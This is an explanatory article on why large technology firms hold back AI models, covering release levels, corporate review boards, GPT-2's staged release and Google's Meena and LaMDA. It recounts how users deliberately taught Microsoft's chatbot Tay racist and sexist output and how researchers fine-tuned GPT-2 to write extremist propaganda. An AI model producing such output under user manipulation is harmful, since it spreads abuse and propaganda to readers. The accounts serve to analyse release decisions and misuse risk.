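# Why large firms hold back their own AI models: safety reviews, brand risk and conflicts with existing business

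## What stands between a research model and the public

Large technology firms such as Google, Microsoft and Meta do not release all the artificial intelligence (AI) models that their research groups build. Some are only described in scientific papers. Others are limited to the firm's staff or a few partners, either for months or permanently. Examples include LaMDA, a conversational model that Google kept inside the company in the early 2020s, and the models that developers withheld in 2026. Firms often present these decisions as caution, but outsiders have trouble checking this because most accounts come from the firms or their former staff.

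Many of these cases involve language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text how words follow one another and then write answers one likely piece at a time. Developers do not write the answers by hand, users can type anything, and the same question can bring different answers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Testers can therefore check only a sample of the outputs.

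### From the research group to a product

A research group usually finishes with a trained model, a set of test scores and perhaps a paper, none of which is a product. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters, web access and other software. In a large firm, a product group has to build that surrounding system, pay for the computers that run it and deal with complaints. The product group has its own budget and usually an existing product to look after. If no product group wants the model, it stays with the research group, even if nobody decided against releasing it.

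Even a product group that wants to release a model needs other teams to agree. Lawyers look for liability and breaches of regulation. Policy staff think about governments, communications staff about what a journalist might write, and safety staff about harm to users and third parties. Any of them can object, and an objection can stop a launch, delay it or reduce its scope.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes two separate checks. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of models, while experts review the risks of applications that use those models. An application can therefore fail its review even if the model it uses was approved.

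Microsoft sorts its launches by risk, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned feature, and software then determines which requirements apply. A case goes to a "Sensitive Uses" review if a foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release and handled more than 450 sensitive cases. A council of corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and business functions oversees the programme, so people responsible for revenue help to supervise those who assess harm.

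Both accounts come from the companies and describe the procedure as they designed it. Interviews with 17 practitioners in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) give a less orderly picture. Eight of the practitioners had an internal review board at their organisation. Three of these boards had no power to decide anything, including the only one in the technology sector. The other five decided by vote, by consensus or through their chairs. The sample is small, and most of the boards were in health and finance.

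*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 studies of people who do "responsible AI" work, such as work on fairness, safety and privacy. Five of the nine authors are at Microsoft Research. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Staff have to fit their checks into timelines and budgets set by product teams, and leaders push back when the checks cost money or delay a launch. Many of the studies deal with fairness testing and similar tasks rather than the decision to release a large model, so they do not settle how firms make that decision. But they do make it less likely that a safety team with a veto is what holds back an otherwise eager company. When a large firm shelves a model, someone with more authority than a reviewer has probably agreed to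 it.

### Five degrees of access

A firm has options between keeping a model secret and releasing it fully. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems that developers disclosed between 2018 and 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. A slightly different division is more convenient for describing large firms' decisions: paper only, internal deployment, limited access, general availability and downloadable weights. Deployment here means putting a model into use by the firm's own staff, chosen outsiders or the public.

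In a paper-only release, the firm publishes a description of the model but keeps the model private. Outsiders see samples that the firm has picked, and Solaiman warns that such samples give little insight into what a system can do in general. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were both paper-only in early 2023. The firm keeps full control of the model, but it cannot take back the ideas it has published, and a paper that explains the training method makes it easier for others to build their own version.

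Internal deployment is use of a model by the firm's own staff and systems, without public access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it in much the same way, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) adds that it can be temporary or permanent. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. While a model is deployed only internally, the firm can change, restrict or switch it off at any time, and few people outside would know. But the firm cannot undo the work the model has already done, such as code that now runs in other products. The firm may also be getting a good deal of use out of a model it withholds from the public.

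Limited access opens the model to outside testers, partners or customers whom the firm has vetted. The firm can watch what they do and revoke their access, though its control is somewhat limited because people share passwords and screens. It has much less control if it gives testers a copy of the model instead of a connection to its own servers, because they can pass the copy on. A leak can also defeat a plan to release a model gradually. In 2022 the start-up Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers first, planning to release the model's files later, but the files leaked after 12 days.

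General availability means that any customer or member of the public who accepts the terms can use the model. The model still runs on servers that the firm controls, so after launch the firm can update the safety filters, monitor patterns of use, cut off an account or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sets out. However, wider access brings in more malicious users as well as ordinary ones and affects the firm's ability to intervene, a trade-off that *Beyond Release* (2025) examines. The firm cannot recall answers that people have already read or copied, and it cannot keep everything about the model secret. Outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by sending questions through the company's programming interface, and a competitor can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, a technique known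 as distillation.

The last degree of release is downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output, and anyone who has them can run the model without the firm. Users can copy them, alter them, pass them on and strip out the safeguards without the developer seeing. The firm can take the file off its website or publish a better version, but existing copies stay in circulation. A licence and the cost of hardware powerful enough to run a large model still limit use, but only weakly.

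A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the tests before release matter more here than at any other degree of release. OpenAI ran such tests on its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's closed frontier models on practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Leading downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same. These results suggest both that the model came close to the best closed systems in a dangerous field and that it added little to what anybody could already download. Some companies judge a release by its "marginal risk", the harm it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible.

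### Three losses from one wrong answer

Three constraints come up repeatedly when firms explain, or others try to explain, why a model was not released more widely.

- A **safety review** is a company procedure that judges the harm a model could do and can approve, change, delay or refuse its deployment. (A board without decision power, like three of those that Hadley and colleagues describe, does not meet this definition. It only advises.)
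- **Brand risk** is the expected loss to a firm's reputation, and to the sales of its other products, if a model fails in public.
- A **business conflict** exists where a new model would reduce income from a product the firm already sells, or upset that product's partners.

Suppose a search company adds a chatbot to its results page, and a woman who takes a blood thinner asks it whether she can also take a common painkiller. The chatbot wrongly tells her that the combination is safe, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. Safety reviews are meant to prevent injuries like hers. The company also faces brand risk, because a newspaper runs the story with its name in the headline and some readers start to distrust its ordinary search results as well. Finally, the chatbot conflicts with the company's existing advertising business. Because the woman got her answer in the chat window,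 she never clicked on the pharmacy advertisement that the old results page would have shown her, and the company lost the fee for the click.

The example is invented, but questions of this kind are common. Microsoft reports that nearly one in five health-related conversations with its Copilot chatbot involve people assessing their own symptoms.

A chatbot can injure a user, damage the company's reputation or reduce its advertising clicks without doing all three. If its medical answer leads to bleeding but no one traces the injury to the chatbot, the company gets no bad press. A crude joke about a politician can make headlines without injuring anyone. The company loses the advertising click even when the medical answer is correct, and a better chatbot would probably reduce clicks more than a bad one.

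Safety, brand risk and conflicts with existing business also call for different remedies. More accurate medical answers, or a rule that refers drug questions to a pharmacist, would prevent injuries. A separate product name or an "experimental" label would protect the brand but do very little for the patient. Advertisements inside the chat window, or a subscription fee, would ease the business conflict even if the model were no more reliable. So when a firm releases a model it had held back, a recent change to the model, its label or the way the firm earns money from it may indicate which concern had delayed the release.

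Within a company, concern about harm is harder to separate from concern about the brand. One of the finance boards in the study by Hadley and colleagues reviewed harm but measured its success by the absence of public failures, which is a brand measure. Deng and colleagues found that staff who want more safety work often argue for it in terms of reputation, long-term profit and coming regulation, because leaders listen to those arguments. A memo about bad headlines may come from someone who is worried about patients. Conversely, some of the studies they reviewed describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations.

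### Poor models, high costs and the law

Two simpler explanations can account for many of the same facts. Every case should be checked against both before anyone praises the firm for restraint or accuses it of protecting revenue.

The first possible reason a model goes unreleased is that it was too poor or too costly to run. Research papers are a bad guide to this, because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". The same system can excel at hard tasks and fail at easy ones. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level while it was still unreleased. Such a result shows that a model is strong at mathematics, but not that the firm had a usable product ready and chose to withhold it.

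Cost is a similar obstacle. A research team pays to run a model on a test, whereas a company with a free product pays for every question users ask. The newer "reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more computing power for each question. Outsiders can seldom check either point, because little is publicly known about how the most advanced models are evaluated and deployed. Quality also overlaps with safety, since a chatbot that makes up drug interactions is both unreliable and dangerous. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the firm would have launched the model if its mistakes had been harmless.

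The other simple explanation is that a law or government order prevented the release. When a firm offers a model in one country but not another, the law is a likely reason, though not the only possible one. Google phases its launches around the world partly to allow time for safety work in different languages and regions. Laws can also apply to models that a firm uses only internally. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most advanced models. It is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act also covers internal deployment, and Pistillo sets out arguments on both sides. Such rules make it harder to tell why a firm held a model back, since a safety review that delays a model may exist partly to comply with a statute.

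### The reason a firm gives

The **stated ground** is the reason a firm gives for a restriction, which may or may not be the reason that decided it. Solaiman notes that developers may withhold training code and technical details because of competition, intellectual property or fear of misuse. A firm can have all three reasons and mention only the last. Larger language models, especially those from large companies, have tended to be more closed than small ones. This pattern is equally consistent with larger models being more dangerous and with large companies having more to protect.

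Firms may also have commercial motives unrelated to harm, bad publicity or lost traffic. Stix and colleagues expect that AI companies may limit outside access to their best models so they can use them first to speed up their own research and gain a competitive advantage. A firm's talk about safety doesn't show whether safety is its real motive, because a firm seeking this advantage would also have good reason to talk about safety.

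A firm's reason for holding back a model deserves somewhat more trust if the firm wrote it down before the model existed than if it gave the reason afterwards. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft commits to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Outsiders can check later decisions against this commitment, although Microsoft still decides what counts as sufficient.

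## Tay, GPT-2 and the first company review boards, 2016 to 2021

Large technology companies acknowledged to Reuters that around 2016 they launched chatbots and photo-tagging services with few ethical safeguards, and dealt with misuse or biased results in later updates (Claims Journal, 2021). Microsoft set up an AI ethics committee in 2017, and Google and IBM followed in 2018. The best-known failure before these committees existed was Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

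### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search group launched the chatbot Tay in March 2016 (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay imitated a young American woman on Twitter and adapted to the people who wrote to it. Some users deliberately fed it offensive phrases, and within hours it was producing racist and sexist posts of its own. It also expressed support for Adolf Hitler. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours of launch, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

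Testing Tay before launch might not have caught the problem, because some of its behaviour came from what users taught it afterwards. A reviewer would have had to consider what hostile users would do with a program that learned from them.

Microsoft's explanation shifted over two days. On Thursday a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He was "deeply sorry" for the "offensive and hurtful tweets", which he said did not represent "who we are or what we stand for". That sentence addresses both the harm to readers and the company's brand, but doesn't show which weighed more. Lee said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

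Tay made some Google employees worry about the risks of chatbots while their colleagues were building one called Meena, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) called Tay a "canonical example" of the harm that people with little skill and few resources can cause through an AI system. The paper added that OpenAI's own model, GPT-2, did not keep learning from its users, so trolls were unlikely to corrupt it in the same way, but anyone could still write a malicious prompt.

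### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

Google's rules grew out of employee protests over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense contract under which the company worked on AI to automatically identify and track potential drone targets such as cars. Google dropped the project after the protests. In 2018 it promised not to use its AI in military weapons, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven AI principles. According to Fox Business, the principles aimed to limit the spread of unfairly biased technology and required, for example, that AI tools be accountable to people and "built and tested for safety".

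Tay had malfunctioned in public, whereas the protest over Maven was about what a customer would do with software that worked. A company that wanted to avoid both problems therefore had to review how a model would be used as well as the model itself. The Maven protest also came from employees, and a firm that depends on scarce engineers has reason to listen to them even if no user is at risk and the press is not interested.

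Google's principles are too general to settle more than a few cases by themselves. "Tested for safety", for example, sets no limit on how many wrong or offensive answers a chatbot may give. Google's leadership later cited the principles on safety and fairness when it refused even a limited release of its chatbot Meena, but someone first had to judge that Meena fell short of them.

### A loan application goes to committee

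The heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM described such decisions in interviews with Reuters. The most detailed example began in September 2020, when a financial company asked Google's cloud division, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, to help it decide whom to lend money to.

A possible sale triggered the review. Google Cloud had two ethics committees. One, which staff called Lemonaid, looked at potential deals, and the other, Iced Tea, examined services that the division already sold or planned to sell. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses process, in its 2026 form, would almost certainly cover a lending tool, because credit affects people's life opportunities.

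Each company staffed its review panel with its own employees, but the mix of members varied. Lemonaid had about 20 members, including managers, social scientists and engineers. Google's company-wide body, the Advanced Technology Review Council, had more than a dozen top executives and engineers. Microsoft's panel brought together specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering, and IBM's board had about 20 department leaders.

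**The evidence** in the lending case was mostly reasoning about a system that Google had not yet built. The system would have to learn from past lending data, and if lenders had treated some groups unfairly, it could learn to do the same. Removing race from the data would not necessarily help, because an address or a job history can stand in for it. Boards elsewhere sometimes had less to go on. The one technology-sector board in Hadley and colleagues' interviews reviewed documentation, met as needed during the release process and relied on volunteers.

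Lemonaid unanimously rejected the proposal in October 2020, after weeks of discussion. It had turned down three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company. This time it also adopted a policy of declining every deal related to creditworthiness until the concerns about bias were resolved. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on both cloud committees, and a counterpart in sales had been eager for a broader ruling. A clear rule probably has some advantages for a sales team over having the committee reject deals one by one.

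A panel could also choose an option between full approval and outright rejection. Google's council held back new services that detect emotions, and Microsoft's panel approved a voice product with conditions. IBM's board turned down one customer's request, saying a simpler method would be enough.

It is least clear who could overrule a panel. At both companies, hard cases reached executives responsible for the whole business. Microsoft's reviewers consulted the company's president, Brad Smith, on the voice product. At Google, a ruling by the council of senior executives led the cloud division's committee to re-examine a service that was already on sale. The Reuters article describes no case of an executive reversing a panel's refusal, but the people interviewed ran the panels and had little reason to volunteer one.

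Microsoft and Google both still review AI products in 2026, on a larger scale. Microsoft has kept the Sensitive Uses name. Its panel debated the voice product for more than two years, but the company now handles hundreds of sensitive cases a year, so the typical review must be far shorter. The decisions Google described in 2021 were about deals and features, but its 2026 procedure also covers the models themselves.

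### Harm and reputation in four refusals

Of these cases, the lending decision is the best evidence that a review could stop a company from pursuing revenue. Google expected AI-based credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. But people could lose access to credit because of their race or gender. Discrimination in lending is also illegal in many countries, and a story about racist loan software from Google would have hurt the brand. All three were reasons to decline, so the unanimous vote doesn't show which of them persuaded the members. Google gave up only income it hoped to earn from a future product, and the committee told the sales team that the division still aimed to develop credit applications someday.

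Reputation played a larger part in the emotion recognition case. Since 2015 Google had sold a service that sorted photos of people into four expressions: joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. In 2020 the senior council held back new services of this kind, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings, so inferring emotions could be insensitive. Iced Tea then blocked 13 more emotions that the cloud division had planned to add, including embarrassment and contentment. It was also considering a replacement that would describe a frown or a smile without interpreting it.

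"Insensitive" suggests offence, which is close to brand risk. But a misreading could also do real damage if, say, an employer used the tool to screen applicants. A simpler possible motive is product quality, because a tool that labels frowns as anger works poorly if frowns don't reliably mean anger. The proposed replacement would fix all three problems, so it doesn't show which one was the motive.

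Microsoft's **voice imitation** software, Custom Neural Voice, could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. It could restore speech to people who had lost it, but it could also fake a recording of a politician. Microsoft fully released it in February 2021, on condition that the person whose voice it copies has verifiably consented and that a team with trained staff approves each purchase. A company worried only about its name could have sold the software under another label. Checking consent protects the person being imitated, so concern about harm was probably part of the reason for the delay, although the check also makes a scandal involving Microsoft less likely.

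Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its face-recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. The company's ethics board declined on privacy grounds, because people could do the checks by hand without keeping photographs for an AI database. But six months later IBM announced that it was leaving the face-recognition business altogether. If the company already had doubts about the product, it gave up little by refusing one more customer.

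All four accounts come from the people who made or oversaw the decisions, and their employers agreed to the interviews. Rights activists told Reuters that internal committees can't be truly independent and that competition limits what they disclose. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, thought transparent and independent company committees would be better than any other solution, but called the idea unrealistic. The companies said acting responsibly was in their financial interest. This is probably true of many refusals, which is one reason it is so hard to sort them into ethical and commercial ones.

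None of the four cases involved a large general-purpose language model. A panel can ask whether a lending tool should exist because the tool has one use, but a simple yes or no works poorly for a model that can write any kind of text and has thousands of uses, most of them harmless.

### GPT-2 in four instalments

By February 2019 OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue almost any opening with several fairly coherent paragraphs. On familiar topics about half of the samples were reasonable, while others described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

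OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would publish only a much smaller version of GPT-2 for the time being. OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because people could use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It also withheld the training data and training code. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to give the field time to discuss the consequences first.

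**Staged release** means publishing smaller or weaker versions of a model first and stronger ones later, while watching for misuse. OpenAI adopted the term in May 2019. Its February announcement of GPT-2 had promised only further public discussion after six months. OpenAI published Solaiman and Brundage's report in August and updated it in November. The November version describes everything since February as one staged process, which makes it look somewhat more planned than it did in the first announcement.

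| 2019 | Largest version available | Share of full size | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | The full model could produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | about a quarter | Many groups could already train a similar system |
| August | 774 million | half | More than five groups had told it of their own replications |
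| November | 1.5 billion | all | No strong evidence of misuse, and little gain in credibility over the August version |

OpenAI released each version of GPT-2 with downloadable weights, so it could not recall a version after release and could only withhold the next one. The intervals between releases were therefore useful mainly as time to decide whether to continue. Solaiman later noted that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

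Between its staged releases of GPT-2, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the versions it was withholding, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure connection. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting it. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists, and the University of Oregon examined bias.

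In Cornell's survey, the three larger versions of GPT-2 scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model, but the larger increase had come with the version it had already published in August.

Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and showed that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Errors add up on a large platform, where a filter that wrongly flagged 5% of posts written by people would flag 50,000 in every million.

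Second, the company watched for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues report that people there discussed misusing GPT-2, and a few had explicit plans, but the discussion had declined by mid-May and those involved showed little technical understanding. Staff found no clear evidence of people sharing malicious code, and no large-scale misuse. They could see little of what states or sophisticated criminal groups were doing, though they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

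This record fits at least three explanations: the delay may have prevented harm, GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or the people most able to misuse it may have done so undetected. For most of the nine months the public had only the smaller versions, so the absence of visible misuse was weak evidence about the largest one. OpenAI also had no similar model, released all at once in February, to compare it with.

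Other groups' capabilities seem to have influenced OpenAI's release decisions at least as much as the safety findings did. By August, graduates of Brown University had published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it was feasible, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters. In its August post, OpenAI said that the research on credibility had made it "more cautious about releasing language models", but it released the next model in the same post. Withholding a model protects very little once equivalents are available. OpenAI released the final model after others had published larger ones, and said it was completing the sequence mainly to give the field a full test case.

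### Caution or publicity?

Many researchers didn't believe OpenAI's stated reason for withholding GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative response from academics in language processing, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. According to VentureBeat, critics including François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the episode a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The researcher Matt Gardner also complained, in a post reproduced by The Next Web, that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers Gardner knew of had.

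Other critics accepted that OpenAI might be sincere but still thought the policy was bad. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, argued that it hurt students and academics with the fewest resources while doing little to stop a determined attacker from copying the model. Vanya Cohen, who had worked on the Brown replication, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own text. The EFF, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model but objected to the company hinting at dangers without backing up its claims.

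Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they weren't confident people would use the model more for good than for ill. Jack Clark, the policy director, argued that if AI researchers ever built truly dangerous systems, they would need past examples of how to handle a release. There were hardly any in 2019, so OpenAI was producing one.

Clark's argument partly concedes the charge that this was a publicity stunt. Starting a public debate requires attention, so the publicity was part of the plan, but that doesn't make the concern false. OpenAI later published nine months of follow-up work, including results that made its own detector look inadequate, which is more than a stunt required. Its wording was also more modest than people now remember. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI, but in the February announcement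 OpenAI cited only "concerns about malicious applications".

Warning the public about the model had apparently given some people the idea of misusing it, a harm that the critics of February 2019 could not have known about. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the first announcement had led to the talk of misuse on the forums they monitored.

OpenAI restricted GPT-2 even though it had no search engine or advertising business that a text generator could damage, so a developer can hold back a model without a conflict with its existing products. Its reputational incentives differed from those of larger firms, though. A little-known laboratory can gain attention by announcing concerns about its own model, while Microsoft, after Tay, had much more to lose from a chatbot that worried people.

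A few developers copied the approach in 2019. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their fake-news model Grover in steps, and the start-up Hugging Face kept some of its models private. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was of little use for work that was so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent. The Decoder concludes that the idea did not catch on. Most companies tested a model, added safeguards and then released it.

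Clark has since become more doubtful about acting on forecasts of this kind. In a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he wrote that the predicted harms of AI do tend to arrive, but that people have judged poorly when they will arrive, on what scale and how severely. By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer again called a model too dangerous for the public until April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public (Nolan, 2026).

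## Google's chatbot kept inside the company, 2020 to 2022

While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, Google was working on a conversational model that few people outside the company knew about. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, had started it as a side project around 2018 and named it Meena. By January 2022 it had become LaMDA, a model about fifty times larger. Google's researchers published test results for both systems, and several people later described the requests to release them, so the reasons executives gave can be compared with what the researchers had measured.

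### Meena's conversation scores

Google trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. To find out how well it talked, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, had paid crowd workers answer two questions about each reply. The first was whether it made sense in context. If it did, the second was whether it was specific to that conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to someone who loves tennis, but it would fit dozens of other conversations equally well. The overall score, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA), is the mean of the two percentages:

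SSA = (% sensible + % specific) / 2

Asking raters whether replies are specific stops a program from scoring well with bland ones. The researchers built a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible but none specific, so its SSA was 35%.

In free conversation Meena scored 79%. People talking to each other scored 86%, the average of the share of their replies that made sense (97%) and the share that were specific (75%). The best of the other chatbots in the test, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, reached 56%. Two late adjustments, a rule against repetition and a better way of choosing words, had raised Meena's score from 72%. Before them, about a third of its conversations became repetitive towards the end. In one, it told a user that a scarecrow had won an award for being "outstanding in his field", then reused the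 punchline for a chicken, a mouse and the user.

The researchers also found that perplexity, an automatic measure of a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text, predicted the raters' scores. Meena's perplexity was 10.2, roughly as if it were choosing among ten options each time. Differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA between versions of the model. This suggested that Google could improve the chatbot's conversation by making the model better at predicting text, for instance with more data and computing power.

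But the test had little to do with the dangers Tay had exposed. Nobody encouraged the crowd workers to provoke the chatbot, and the fixed set of test conversations contained no factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah runs. A filter removed potentially toxic replies before publication, but Adiwardana and colleagues reported no safety score.

In Google's announcement of Meena, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that the company was "not currently releasing an external research demo" because of the challenges of safety and bias. They added that Google might publish the model checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, in the coming months to help other researchers. Withholding a demo while considering releasing the weights is slightly odd if misuse was the main worry, since a company can switch off a demo but can't recall weights.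 It makes more sense if Google was worried about what the public would see its chatbot say, although researchers are also a smaller and more careful audience.

### LaMDA's safety and groundedness scores

Noam Shazeer later joined the project. He had helped develop the Transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and similar systems. The team renamed the project LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, compared with Meena's 2.6 billion, and was trained on nearly 40 times as much text.

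This time *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) did measure safety, comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case ones that people had rated or corrected.

| Measure | What it counts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | Replies that make sense in context | 80.2% | 92.3% |
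| Specificity | Replies that are particular to the conversation | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interestingness | Replies that are witty, surprising or insightful | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safety | Replies that break none of Google's safety rules | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Groundedness | Replies with factual claims that a known source supports, as a share of all replies with factual claims | 57.9% | 73.2% |

LaMDA was already close to people in conversational quality. In the Meena study, people who answered the same 1,477 prompts as LaMDA scored 94% for sensibleness and 69% for specificity. LaMDA scored about two points lower for sensibleness and ten points higher for specificity, though different raters judged it. It also beat the crowd workers in its own study on interestingness, but Thoppilan and colleagues thought this was a weak comparison because those workers had not been paid to give interesting answers.

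On safety and groundedness, the researchers called their models "still far from the crowdworkers' performance". They charted the human scores without listing the figures, but since no score can exceed 100%, people can't have led LaMDA by more than 4.8 points on safety or 26.8 points on groundedness. The safety gap was small, but more than 500 million people a month were using Google's voice-controlled helper, Assistant. If each asked one question and one answer in 10,000 was unsafe, Google would produce 50,000 unsafe answers a month.

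LaMDA's error rate in ordinary use could have been higher or lower than the tests suggest. The safety test used 1,458 turns from conversations in which people deliberately tried to provoke the model, and a 95.2% score means about 70 replies failed. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) noted in *LaMDA*, a post on Google's research blog, that the company had designed the safety and groundedness tests to be especially difficult.

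**How the safety filter worked.** LaMDA first wrote several possible replies, then predicted how human raters would judge each one. It discarded those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by this sum, where P is the predicted probability of a favourable rating:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The user received the top-ranked reply. To train the filter, Google collected about 48,000 turns of conversation and had three crowd workers check each reply against the company's rules. Without fine-tuning, safety rose only from 84.8% in the smallest model to 88% in the largest. More computing power could therefore fix much of what was wrong with Meena's conversation, but not safety, the problem Google had cited for withholding the chatbot.

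LaMDA's safety rules prohibited slurs, dangerous misinformation and instructions for violence, but also shocking profanity, positions for or against a political candidate, and "opinions likely to incite strong disagreement". The last two concern brand risk at least as much as injury. Thoppilan and colleagues combined all these violations into one safety score and called this a key limitation, because it gave no way to weigh them differently. A reply could fail for helping someone to poison a partner or for containing a swear word, so the score doesn't separate harm from embarrassment.

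The rules also prohibited medical and financial advice. That was a cautious choice for a research model, but people often ask Google about their health and money, and a chatbot that followed the rules would have had to refuse many of those questions.

Fine-tuning for safety did not always produce a better answer. When a tester wrote "I am feeling depressed", the untuned model suggested a walk, then calling a friend, and finally a psychiatrist. The tuned LaMDA recommended stand-up comedy to make the person laugh and forget about it.

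LaMDA checked facts by writing a draft, sending queries to a search tool, and revising the draft using the results, for up to four rounds in the researchers' example. LaMDA wrote in one draft that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, though his career was nearly over before her first solo exhibition. It found no support for this claim and replaced it with a sourced remark about her training in Japanese flower arrangement.

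The check often failed. In another conversation, LaMDA twice correctly denied that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, then told the user he had brought back moon rocks. When it played Mount Everest for a lesson, about 30% of its replies contained claims that raters couldn't trace to a known source. A version that recommended music gave broken links in about 7% of replies. Thoppilan and colleagues described their work as a recipe from which Google might eventually make "production-ready versions".

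### Requests to release the chatbot

The most detailed history of the requests is a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, which Fox Business republished. The report relies on different sources for different decisions.

| When | Proposal | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A limited release of Meena, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 | Google's leadership refused, citing safety and fairness | Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020 |
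| Around 2020, exact date not given | Access for outside researchers | Executives refused | Unnamed people |
| From 2020 | Use of the chatbot in Google Assistant | The Assistant team ran experiments, but no public version followed | Unnamed people familiar with the work |
| Later, before the end of 2021 | A public demonstration | Executives refused | Unnamed people |
| May 2022 | A version of LaMDA at Google's annual conference | Google considered it and decided against it | Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired |
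| August 2022 | Structured demonstrations in an app called AI Test Kitchen | Google released them | Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* |

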